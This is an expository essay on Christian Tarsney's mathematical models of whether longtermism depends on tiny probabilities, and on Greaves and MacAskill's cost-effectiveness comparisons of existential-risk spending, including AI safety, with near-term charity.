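# Christian Tarsney's finding that longtermism may rest on tiny probabilities, and how philosophers have responded

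## Tarsney's question and his two models of the far future

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of our actions on the far future. Its advocates include the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, and their basic argument is that the future could be vast. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, it could survive for some 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If our descendants settle other stars, they could support far larger populations than Earth can. Most of the good and bad that could ever happen is therefore in the far future, and an action with a slight chance of improving that future may have a higher expected value than an action with large and certain benefits today. Expected value is the average of an action's possible values, each weighted by its probability.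 A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, which is higher than the expected value of saving four people for certain.

The natural objection is that nobody can predict events that far ahead. In a 2019 talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asked his audience to imagine an educated person of the sixteenth century forecasting the year 2019, and then to remember that longtermists hope to shape events thousands or millions of years away. He collects stronger evidence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert political and economic forecasts often do little better than chance, and the few studies that compare short and long horizons find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Human societies may also be chaotic, in which case differences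 too small to measure today would produce large differences later. The evidence is limited, since Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead, and Tetlock's experts still did somewhat better than chance at five years. G. E. Moore raised the same worry in 1903, when he wrote that nobody acting on a rational view of consequences would rely on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries.

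Longtermists and their critics can agree that the future is big and hard to predict. They disagree about whether, as we look further ahead, its importance grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. This question is quantitative, so Tarsney built models to answer it.

Tarsney did most of this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he was a research fellow from 2018 to 2022. According to his CV (2025), he has been at the University of Toronto since August 2025. The 2019 talk included an early result, and drafts followed in May 2020 and April 2022. The institute issued the paper as its working paper 3-2022, and the journal *Synthese* published the final version in 2023. The structure of the argument stayed the same throughout, but one change to the numbers is instructive.

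### What Tarsney assumes

Tarsney grants longtermists their preferred ethics but tries to choose empirical estimates that disfavour longtermism. If the longtermist option still wins, the result should also hold under more favourable estimates. His ethical assumptions, which he calls expectational utilitarianism, are that a rational person assigns a precise probability to every possibility that matters to a decision, that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and that we should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions, but an objection from unpredictability is only interesting if it works on someone who accepts all of them.

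He also considers only projects that aim at a persistent difference, meaning a change that puts the world into a better state that lasts, where the worse state would also have lasted. Suppose that campaigners win a constitutional right. Their victory does little for the far future if a later government repeals the right, or if the next generation would have won it anyway. Finding an important difference that lasts is hard. Anyone can make a trivial one by burying a corrosion-resistant object, and be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years.

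A critic could instead doubt that we can change the world much, or that the change would be an improvement. Tarsney concentrates on persistence for two reasons. First, general doubts about whether donors can change things for the better also apply to public health spending, so they don't alter its comparison with longtermist spending. Second, naive estimates of the far future's value are so large that only a very powerful effect could reduce them to the size of near-term benefits, and impermanence compounding over thousands of years is such an effect.

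Tarsney represents impermanence with "exogenous nullifying events", later events after which the original intervention no longer matters. "Exogenous" means that the probability of these events does not depend on which project the donor funds. For a project that tries to prevent human extinction, a negative nullifying event is a later catastrophe that destroys civilization anyway, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen. A positive nullifying event is the appearance of a civilization where there would otherwise have been none, because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere. If a new civilization would have replaced an extinct humanity after a million years, then preventing the extinction gained only a million years of civilization.

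The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year. If r is constant, the probability that none has happened by year t is e⁻ʳᵗ. With r at one in 10,000, this is about 37% after 10,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 100,000 years. Mathematically, r is the same as a discount rate. Tarsney's donor cares about future people as much as present ones, but the chance that her gift still makes a difference to them decays exponentially.

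### A million dollars, spent two ways

The donor in Tarsney's example can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries (N) or on reducing existential risk (L), for instance through research on dangerous new pathogens. Existential risk usually means the risk of any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but here it is in effect the risk of extinction.

Tarsney bases N on a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs about $3,000. At that rate, a million dollars saves about 333 lives. He counts each as 30 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in good health, or their equivalent), for a total of 10,000. He calls this amount one valon (V). The donor should choose L if its expected value, EV(L), is more than 1 V.

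### The cubic growth model

In the first model, humanity survives the next 1,000 years and then starts to settle other stars at a steady speed in all directions. The far future begins at that point, which Tarsney calls t = 0. The expected value of L is

EV(L) = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where the integral runs from t = 0 until the last stars burn out, around 10¹⁴ years later. The bracket is the value of having a civilization rather than none in year t: the value on Earth, vₑ, plus the value per settled star, vₛ, times the number of stars settled by then, n(t). The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that the donor's gift still matters in that year. Adding up all the years gives the value of entering the far future with a civilization. Multiplying by p, the amount by which the gift raises the probability of that happening, gives the expected value of the gift.

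Tarsney gets p from a deliberately crude calculation. He thinks it safe to say that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for 1,000 years, the probability of survival would rise by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ over 1,000 years. A million dollars pays for about ten people to work for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Two trillionths of one percent is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he uses as p.

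This is almost certainly too low. It assumes that the donor's dollars have the average effect of an all-out effort, although the first dollars spent on a neglected problem should do more than the last, and money spent now can avert disasters that money spent in 500 years cannot. Tarsney notes that published estimates imply larger figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's (2017) estimates for biosecurity imply a p between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Todd's (2017) for extinction risk in general implies 10⁻⁷. Tarsney advises against taking any of them too seriously, but the spread of almost seven orders of magnitude matters later.

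Tarsney also assumes that Earth keeps producing what it does now, about 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, or 600,000 V. The average star supports 300 million people living roughly as well as happy people do today, which comes to 30,000 V a year. Tarsney admits that the 300 million is "more than a little arbitrary"; he wanted a figure well below Earth's population because most stars are red dwarfs and many will lack good planets. Settlement advances at a tenth of the speed of light. The sphere within 130,000 light years of Earth, which includes the Milky Way, has about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year. Beyond it, stars are about 76,000 times sparser.

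Some of these assumptions favor longtermism. Tarsney concedes that the speed is less cautious than his other figures, and he assumes that each star yields its full value as soon as settlers arrive. He also assumes that a surviving civilization will be good on balance. If civilizations drift between good and terrible conditions, the expected value of keeping one going could be close to zero. He thinks the good and the bad are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but he says the worry deserves more study.

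With these inputs the result can be worked out by hand, as long as settlement stays within the Milky Way. After t years the settled region is a sphere with a radius of 0.1t light years. Its volume is (4/3)π(0.1t)³, and multiplying by the density of stars gives about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars: 92 of them after 1,000 years, 92 million after 100,000. At 30,000 V per star, the settled region produces 0.0028 × t³ valons in year t. The integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over all future time is 6/r⁴, so the total is about 0.0166/r⁴. Multiplying by p leaves

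value from space ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴ valons.

Earth adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r, which is negligible unless r is above roughly 10⁻³ a year. If r is 10⁻⁴ a year, the gift is worth about 3.3 V, three times as much as public health. If r is 10⁻⁵, it is worth 33,000 V. The gift and public health are worth the same when r is about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average (a 1.3% chance per century).

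The answer varies so much because of the fourth power. If nullifying events are ten times rarer, the gift's influence lasts ten times as long, and settlers get ten times as far from Earth. A sphere with ten times the radius holds a thousand times as many stars, so ten times the duration gives ten thousand times the value. This pattern ends once settlers reach the edge of the dense region, after 1.3 million years. At r = 10⁻⁶ the formula would give 330 million V, whereas Tarsney's full calculation gives 47 million V. The gift already beats public health at much higher values of r.

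| r (per year) | EV(L), humanity settles the stars | 99% of that value arrives within | EV(L), humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 V | 542 years | 0.0000012 V |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00034 V | 10,000 years | 0.000012 V |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 V | 100,000 years | 0.00012 V |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 V | 1 million years | 0.0012 V |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million V | 5.6 million years | 0.012 V |
| 10⁻⁸ | 450 billion V | 1 billion years | 1.2 V |

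The same fourth power makes the break-even rate insensitive to nearly everything else. In the May 2020 draft, the near-term option was cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, worth 3,000 quality-adjusted life years, and the break-even rate was 0.000182. Switching to a near-term option more than three times as good lowered the rate by only a quarter. If public health did a hundred times more good than GiveWell's figures suggest, the rate would still be about 0.00004.

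Under the cubic growth model, the dispute therefore depends on r, the input Tarsney is least willing to estimate. He thinks that replacement civilizations appear at a rate of at most one per million years, though estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Anything near the break-even rate must therefore come from catastrophes. The most pessimistic academic estimate of present risk he found, by the astronomer Martin Rees, is that humanity has an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.007 a year. If that rate continued indefinitely, the gift would be worth about two millionths of a valon. Tarsney considers the break-even rate of 0.000135 somewhat high for a long-run rate, which favours longtermism, but within the range of reasonable speculation. He also sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as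 10⁻²⁰.

### Why r stays constant, and how far ahead the value lies

Many longtermists would object to a constant r. They expect existential risk to fall, especially once humanity has spread across many planets and no local disaster can destroy it. Tarsney holds r fixed partly to keep the model simple and partly because doing so counts against longtermism, but he also doubts their reasons. Settling space protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are probably minor risks, but much less against engineered pathogens or hostile artificial superintelligence. The dangers that worry people most today were also mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may keep creating new ones.

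The model's starting date also makes the objection much weaker. Since r applies only from 1,000 years ahead, risk may fall steeply before then without contradicting the model. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute therefore describes the constant rate as compatible with the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which today's danger is temporary. But Tarsney does exclude a further decline after about the year 3000, and given the fourth power, this could greatly weaken the case for longtermism.

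At r = 10⁻⁵, the gift to reduce existential risk is worth 33,000 times as much as a gift to public health, yet nearly all of that value arrives within a million years or so. If lasting projects typically face rates like this, Tarsney suggests, longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. He is tentative about this, since someone who gives substantial probability to rates below 10⁻¹⁰ has good reason to care about what happens billions of years from now.

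### The steady state model

Perhaps humanity will never settle other stars, because it can't or because it doesn't want to. Tarsney's second model drops the space term and lets Earth produce its present 600,000 V a year until the planet becomes uninhabitable, which he puts at 500 million years from now. What remains is simple. Each future year in which the gift still matters contributes p × 600,000 V, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ V, and the expected wait for a nullifying event is 1/r years. Hence

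EV(L) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r valons,

except when r is so small that the 500-million-year limit cuts the sum short. A tenfold fall in r now brings only a tenfold gain. To match public health, r must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which means an average wait of more than 80 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding: the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it without any help from catastrophes.

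The gift's value is also capped at 6 V, which is what 500 million years at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ V a year would add up to if nothing ever nullified the gift. On these inputs, a near-term project just over six times as good as vitamin A supplements would beat L no matter how stable the future turned out to be.

Those inputs are very pessimistic, though, and they matter more here than they did before, because the break-even rate is directly proportional to p and to the value of civilization on Earth. If $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten billion (p = 10⁻¹⁰), and the Solar System eventually supports a hundred times as much value as it does today, the break-even rate is much higher. The change in p raises it 5,000-fold and the richer civilization raises it another 100-fold, to 0.006 a year. That is a 45% chance of a nullifying event every century, a little below Rees's estimate for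 this century. Tarsney thinks that even a civilization confined to one planet could realistically stay below that rate.

A donor who accepts Todd's figure of 10⁻⁷ for p does not even need to assume the richer civilization. The break-even rate is then 0.06 a year with Earth as productive as it is now. The case for L no longer depends on space settlement, whereas it depends on it almost entirely if p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Tarsney ultimately thinks it is a mistake to choose one, because the donor can instead average over her uncertainty about the inputs.

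## How uncertainty rescues the longtermist case and makes it depend on small probabilities

Suppose the donor is almost certain that nullifying events will come once every thousand years on average (r = 10⁻³), but allows one chance in a thousand that they will come only once every million years (r = 10⁻⁶). Assume for now that humanity will settle the stars. If she considers only the more likely rate, the gift to reduce existential risk is worth 0.00034 V, so she should fund public health. But the gift's expected value is the average of its values at the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, rather than its value at the average rate, which is still almost exactly 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁶ the gift is worth 47 million V, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of that rate adds 47,000 V to its expected value, enough to favor it over public health.

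Tarsney therefore thinks it is a mistake to reason from single estimates, even deliberately pessimistic ones. The donor is unsure about r, about how much value a settled star would produce, and about whether anyone will settle the stars. In his models the gift can fall short of public health by at most 1 V but can exceed it by billions of V, so giving weight to a wider range of possibilities tends to favour the gift.

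Uncertainty also relaxes the assumption that r is constant. A nullifying event ends the gift's influence, so the gift can matter in the distant future only if no such event has happened by then, and going that long without one is evidence that the rate is low. In the example above, the lower rate started out a thousand times less probable than the higher one, but 10,000 years without a nullifying event would make it about 22 times as probable. The discount rate for more distant years therefore approaches the lowest rate the donor takes seriously.

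### Minimum credences

Tarsney decides against the textbook procedure, which is to choose a full probability distribution for every input and calculate the gift's expected value from those. The answer would depend heavily on the tails of the distributions, meaning the probabilities of the most extreme values, and nobody has data to estimate them. Even someone who tried to choose pessimistic tails could not be confident that they were pessimistic.

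Tarsney commits to only one point in each distribution. He picks a value favourable to longtermism and asks what is the lowest probability a reasonable person could give to values at least that favourable. He thinks anyone who gives a lower probability is overconfident. He offers these probabilities as minimums rather than as his own best estimates, so they yield a lower bound on the gift's expected value.

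All of them are conditional on humanity surviving the next 1,000 years. Tarsney gives at least 1 in 1,000 to eventual space settlement. Given settlement, he gives at least

- 1 in 1,000 to r being 10⁻⁶ a year or lower;
- 1 in 100 to settlers travelling at 0.8 times the speed of light or faster, where the original model had 0.1;
- 1 in a million to stars that each support at least 10²⁵ happy lives at a time, where the original model had 300 million.

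He calls the last of these the "Dyson spheres" scenario. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of structures that captures most of a star's energy, which here would power computers running simulated minds. The 10²⁵ figure comes from a 2003 estimate by Nick Bostrom. Tarsney converts it to 10²⁰ V per star per year, but since a valon is 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, the correct result is 10²¹. The error makes his Dyson-sphere results about ten times too low, but it doesn't affect any of his conclusions.

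| Favourable assumptions, in addition to space settlement | Minimum credence in all of them together | Minimum EV(L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | 0.0000123 V |
| Low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47.4 V |
| Fast travel | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000138 V |
| Dyson spheres | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 V |
| Low r and fast travel | 10⁻⁸ | 48 V |
| Fast travel and Dyson spheres | 10⁻¹¹ | 6,760 V |
| Low r and Dyson spheres | 10⁻¹² | 158 billion V |
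| All three | 10⁻¹⁴ | 160 billion V |

In each row, Tarsney gives the remaining probability to pessimistic assumptions: r is 10⁻³, and otherwise humanity stays on Earth or the original inputs hold. The larger results are easy to reproduce because nearly all their value comes from the favourable case. For low r alone, multiplying the 1 in 1,000 credence in settlement by the 1 in 1,000 credence in the low rate gives 10⁻⁶. The gift is worth 4.74 × 10⁷ V if both are true, so this case adds 10⁻⁶ × 4.74 × 10⁷ V = 47.4 V to its expected value.

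Adding Dyson spheres raises the value of each star from 3 × 10⁴ to 10²⁰ V a year, a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁵. The gift is then worth about 1.58 × 10²³ V if everything goes right. The credence falls by a factor of only a million, to 10⁻¹², and multiplying it by the value gives 1.58 × 10¹¹ V. Every optimistic assumption except fast travel works this way, lowering the probability but raising the value by a much larger factor. Fast travel adds little because, at low r, settlers have time to fill most of the Milky Way even at a tenth of the speed of light, and going eight times faster only gets them sooner to the sparse space beyond it.

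Multiplying the credences is legitimate if the favourable assumptions are independent, and gives too low a result if they tend to be true together, as Tarsney expects. The credences are harder to defend. An anonymous referee for the journal suggested that the probabilities of Dyson spheres and of travel at 0.8 times light speed might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At that level, no payoff in these models could make up for the improbability. Tarsney answers that this is overconfident, because both technologies appear physically feasible and a civilization with almost any goal would have a use for the extra resources. But he grants that the evidence doesn't compel agreement, and he invites readers to put in their own minimum credences.

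The referee's figures would not change the comparison with public health, because the row for low r uses neither of the disputed assumptions. The gift would still be worth 47 V. To reverse the ranking, the referee would also have to lower the joint credence in settlement and a low r from one in a million to less than about one in 47 million.

In a footnote, Tarsney makes the more questionable assumption that the average value of a settled star is at least zero across all the cases short of Dyson spheres. A star's value could be negative if its inhabitants were miserable. In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that this counts enormous good futures while excluding equally enormous bad ones, such as stars surrounded by computers that simulate suffering. They are right that the assumption needs an argument. A probability of roughly 3 in 10¹⁶ for a future as bad as the Dyson-sphere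 future is good would cancel 30,000 V per star, and anyone who insists on a minimum credence of one in a million for the good version would struggle to justify less than 3 in 10¹⁶ for the bad one. They don't think this overturns the paper's result, because the good extreme probably outweighs the bad, but the table gives a lower bound only for someone who already believes that.

Tarsney points out that the same reasoning may extend to ethics. If the donor also maximizes expected value over rival moral theories, a small credence in total utilitarianism could outweigh all her other moral views, because far more is at stake in the far future under that theory. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way. The Dyson-sphere figures raise a related difficulty. Nobody knows whether simulated minds would have experiences that matter, and it is unclear whether multiplying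 by the probability that they would is the right response.

### How small the probabilities are

The 10⁻¹² in the table is only the credence that the future takes the required form. The gift also has to make the difference between extinction and survival, and Tarsney puts the probability of that at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The probability that the donor's million dollars secures a future with low r and Dyson spheres is therefore about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. She gives up about 333 lives she could expect to save now for that chance.

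Philosophers call such probabilities "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and they call it fanaticism to let arbitrarily small probabilities of sufficiently large payoffs decide a choice. Tarsney says that winning in this way should make longtermists "slightly uneasy". To make the worry more precise, he proposes a measure of how Pascalian a choice is:

1. List the possible payoffs of each option from worst to best.
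2. Cut off the worst outcomes of each option up to some total probability µ, and the best outcomes up to the same probability.
3. Calculate the expected values of what is left.
4. Find the smallest µ at which a different option comes out on top. Call it µ*.

The score is 1 − 2µ*. If the donor would have to discard a quarter of the probability at each end before changing her mind, the score is 0.5 and the choice is not very Pascalian. If discarding one part in a trillion is enough, the score is almost 1. Tarsney offers the score as a rough heuristic, not as a guide to what to choose. The score is also high for any choice between two nearly equal options, because discarding a little probability can reverse their order even when no extreme payoff is involved.

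He then describes two donors with different beliefs about the world. For the first, the gift's advantage over public health depends on several improbable assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. The second prefers the gift unless she ignores a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. She thinks that $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by about 10⁻⁷, and that space settlement, fast travel, enormously valuable stars and a very low r are each more likely than not. Multiplying four even chances gives 1 in 16, and a sixteenth of 10⁻⁷ is close to 10⁻⁸.

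The change in p from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ accounts for nearly seven of the ten orders of magnitude between the two donors, and their opinions about space and stability account for the other three or so. Someone who accepted only the minimum credences would have a more fragile preference for the gift than either donor, since it would disappear once she ignored a probability of around 10⁻²⁰.

On Tarsney's scale, all these cases score almost exactly 1 (even the second donor's choice scores 0.99999998), so µ* is more informative. Tarsney warns against taking either illustration literally. He considers them much less reliable than his estimates of expected value, and he doesn't know at what point, if any, a probability becomes too small to act on.

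### "Serious" but "not fatal"

Tarsney concludes that unpredictability is a serious but not fatal challenge to longtermism, and that it probably has significant implications for how a utilitarian should spend money. The case for reducing existential risk looks robust if we simply maximize expected value, but it depends on what else we believe if we hesitate to act on minuscule probabilities. Tarsney writes in the abstract that longtermists may have to rely either on claims about the world that are "plausible but non-obvious" or on a willingness to be fanatical.

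In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a discussion of the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2021) objected to Tarsney's statement that longtermism prevailed by appealing to "potentially-minuscule probabilities". MichaelA called it false or misleading, because on some plausible views of the world no minuscule probability is needed. Another commenter, jackmalde, replied that the result must depend on fanaticism, since the single estimates had given mixed results and longtermism won clearly only after Tarsney brought in uncertainty. MichaelA answered that acting on an uncertain upside is not in itself fanatical, since people apply for jobs they will probably not get. It becomes fanatical only when the probabilities are minuscule, and whether they are is the open question. The next day jackmalde largely conceded the point.

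Tarsney's text supports MichaelA's substantive point. Tarsney includes the second donor to show that a longtermist need not rely on probabilities near 10⁻¹⁸. Thornley also reads him as saying that longtermism holds up under some plausible worldviews and depends on long-shot gambles under others. The word "potentially" makes the sentence defensible, as MichaelA acknowledged, and Tarsney kept the sentence in the final version. But readers who remember only that sentence and the table are likely to mistake the minimum credences for Tarsney's own estimates.

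In the earlier models, a donor may need to assume little to favor reducing extinction risk. Suppose she accepts Todd's estimate that $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁷, expects humanity to stay on Earth forever, and thinks the annual risk will never fall below Rees's high estimate of 0.007. Her gift is still worth about 8.6 V. To prefer public health, she would have to ignore more than half of a one-in-ten-million chance. Friedman and colleagues suspect that many longtermists are closer to this position than to Tarsney's pessimistic one. They cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Even a one-in-a-million reduction for that amount would be more than a million times Tarsney's p per dollar.

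One in ten million is still a small probability, and someone might call it minuscule. But it is small partly because the gift is small. Todd estimated that $100 billion would reduce the risk by one percentage point.

This conclusion applies to reducing existential risk, and Tarsney doubts that other longtermist projects would do as well. Political reforms are easier to reverse, or to achieve later, so r is probably higher for them than for survival. In the discussion with MichaelA, jackmalde objected that Tarsney hardly argues for this, and that Greaves and MacAskill describe institutions, such as a powerful world government, that might last indefinitely.

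### What could still change the result

Tarsney admits that p could be even lower than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The world might be so chaotic that we can't foresee the effects of our actions even decades ahead, or so set in its course that we can't alter it. Friedman and colleagues add that a sceptic about prediction would never grant him p, since it already covers the gift's effect on survival over 1,000 years, and r applies only after that. Someone might also doubt that p is positive. In MichaelA's thread, MichaelStJules noted that when the hoped-for effect is so small, a slight chance that the project backfires could outweigh it.

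Tarsney is more troubled by the possibility that survival might last without staying good. He replies that the good and the bad are unlikely to cancel exactly. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that survival is worth nothing on average, but it gives no reason to think the average is positive.

He also assumes that the donor can attach a precise probability to everything that matters. She might only be able to say that her credence in space settlement with a low r is between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³. The gift's value from that scenario could then be anywhere from practically zero to 47,000 V, and she could not choose between her options by expected value alone. She also cannot assign probabilities to technologies and ideas that nobody has thought of yet, although these may affect the far future more than anything in the models. Tarsney leaves both problems to later work, but he suspects that longtermism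 would be harder to defend under theories of rational belief that are less favorable to reasoning about tiny probabilities of huge payoffs.

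## Greaves and MacAskill's answer, and whether small probabilities may be ignored

In Tarsney's models, the value of the donor's gift depends on how long its effects last and how small a probability she is willing to act on. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill deal with both problems more simply. They estimate how many people will ever live, look for projects that make a large future more likely, and compare these projects with the best proven ways of helping people now.

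Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, a claim about the most important decisions, such as how a society should spend its money. They say that in these decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about 100 years from now, while Tarsney uses 1,000 years.

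### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the idea that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects usually decide which is better. They accept it for some decisions but not for a society's spending, because they think the world could settle into any of several "persistent states" and we can make a better one more likely. Tarsney calls this making a persistent difference.

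Extinction is their clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. They count humanity's survival as another. They also describe futures controlled by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who hands power to one, and argue that such a regime could last as long as civilization does.

Greaves and MacAskill build duration into their estimate of the number of future people, whereas Tarsney uses a rate r at which later events cancel the effect. Their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, corresponds to ten billion lives per century for a million years, or an r of about 10⁻⁶ a year. Tarsney asks his readers to assign a credence of only 1 in 1,000 to a rate that low. But the estimate is an average, so it is less optimistic than this comparison suggests. A 1 in 1,000 chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for the next billion years would be enough to produce it.

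The evidence about how long humanity will last is indirect. Mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, and our own species' survival so far suggests that we would last at least another 87,000 years if we faced only natural risks. Neither figure accounts for dangers that we create ourselves, and David Thorstad doubts that humanity will survive that long if those dangers are as great as many longtermists believe.

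Eric Schwitzgebel defends a form of the washing-out hypothesis in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that the consequences of any action branch in so many complex ways that we can't justifiably expect to do any non-negligible good more than a billion years from now. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't affect the million-year future behind the lowest estimate, or most of the value in Tarsney's cubic growth model when r is 10⁻⁵.

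Greaves and MacAskill cite Tarsney once, in a footnote acknowledging that the washing-out question is partly about what we can know. They don't use his models. In their 2019 draft, they wrote about "attractor states" and generally assumed 10¹⁵ future people. The 2021 version has three estimates of the future's size and a separate section on fanaticism, but they don't attribute either change to Tarsney. The essay is now a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

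### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term standard. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so a $100 donation saves 0.025 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴. They consider this low, because a one-in-a-trillion chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way alone would produce it. But they sympathize with readers who don't want the argument to depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they repeat the calculations with 10¹⁸ people, which requires a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and with 10¹⁴, which requires neither space settlement nor digital minds.

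| Lives saved or added per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, did more good per dollar than bednets even on the smallest estimate of the future's size, but that opportunity has gone. The remaining chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth this century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that early warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids could cost $1.2 billion,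 so each $100 spent would lower the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the risk of extinction this century is 1 in 22,000 and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. In the smallest future they consider, this spending does slightly less good per dollar than bednets. It would do more good than bednets if the same reduction cost $180 billion, and they describe $250 billion as the extreme upper end of the expected range.

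Spending on AI safety does far more good than spending on bednets in all three futures. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. So $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. At that rate, the spending matches bednets even if only 25 billion people are still to come, which is 250 years' worth at ten billion per century.

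Without space settlement or digital minds, then, the case for further spending depends on the AI estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide it. They have surveys on the size of the risk, including one in which the median estimate among 352 AI researchers was a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, fifty times the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. But the surveys don't measure how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove, and for that Greaves and MacAskill offer only their own judgement.

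Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of beliefs that would defeat the argument. Someone might expect 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk from AI at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit that this is contentious. Even these beliefs imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻¹³, which is five times Tarsney's deliberately low p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

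Greaves and MacAskill also use the case of AI to answer objections from population ethics. Some philosophers deny that the world is worse if happy people never come to exist, so they could dismiss most of the benefit of preventing extinction. But many people may live under a bad AI regime, and improving their lives matters on nearly any view. The AI case therefore supports the argument even for readers who reject total utilitarianism.

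Greaves and MacAskill say the argument depends on these problems being neglected. In 2021 the only major foundation that focused on AI safety was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted 10% of its income to the best longtermist projects. Similarly, Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and that it remains open whether a more expansive form is true.

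### One in 100,000

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Part of their reply is that the probabilities are not especially small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people wear helmets and seat belts to guard against it. By their figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They argue that this spending is no more fanatical than wearing a helmet.

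One answer is that a helmet is cheap, while the same $1 billion could buy bednets that save about 250,000 people. If the society spent the money on the 1-in-100,000 chance instead, it would let those people die and almost certainly avert nothing. The helmet comparison shows that we take probabilities of this size seriously, but not how much we should give up for them.

Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals. A philanthropist who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and they know of no everyday precaution that we clearly take for a chance that small. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which prevents death about one time in a billion. (In this passage they write that $10 billion buys the 1 in 100,000 reduction, but the one-in-ten-billion figure requires $1 billion, the amount they gave earlier.)

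If the $1 million from Tarsney's donor has a proportional share of the effect, it lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, about as much as a seat belt lowers her own risk of death on a ten-mile drive. This is 500,000 times Tarsney's p, which corresponds to a drive of slightly over an inch. With a p of 10⁻⁸, the gift beats public health in his steady state model whenever r is below 0.006 a year, even if humanity never leaves Earth. So if she accepts the AI estimate, her case for giving doesn't depend on Dyson spheres or a very stable future, though it still depends on a chance of one in a hundred million.

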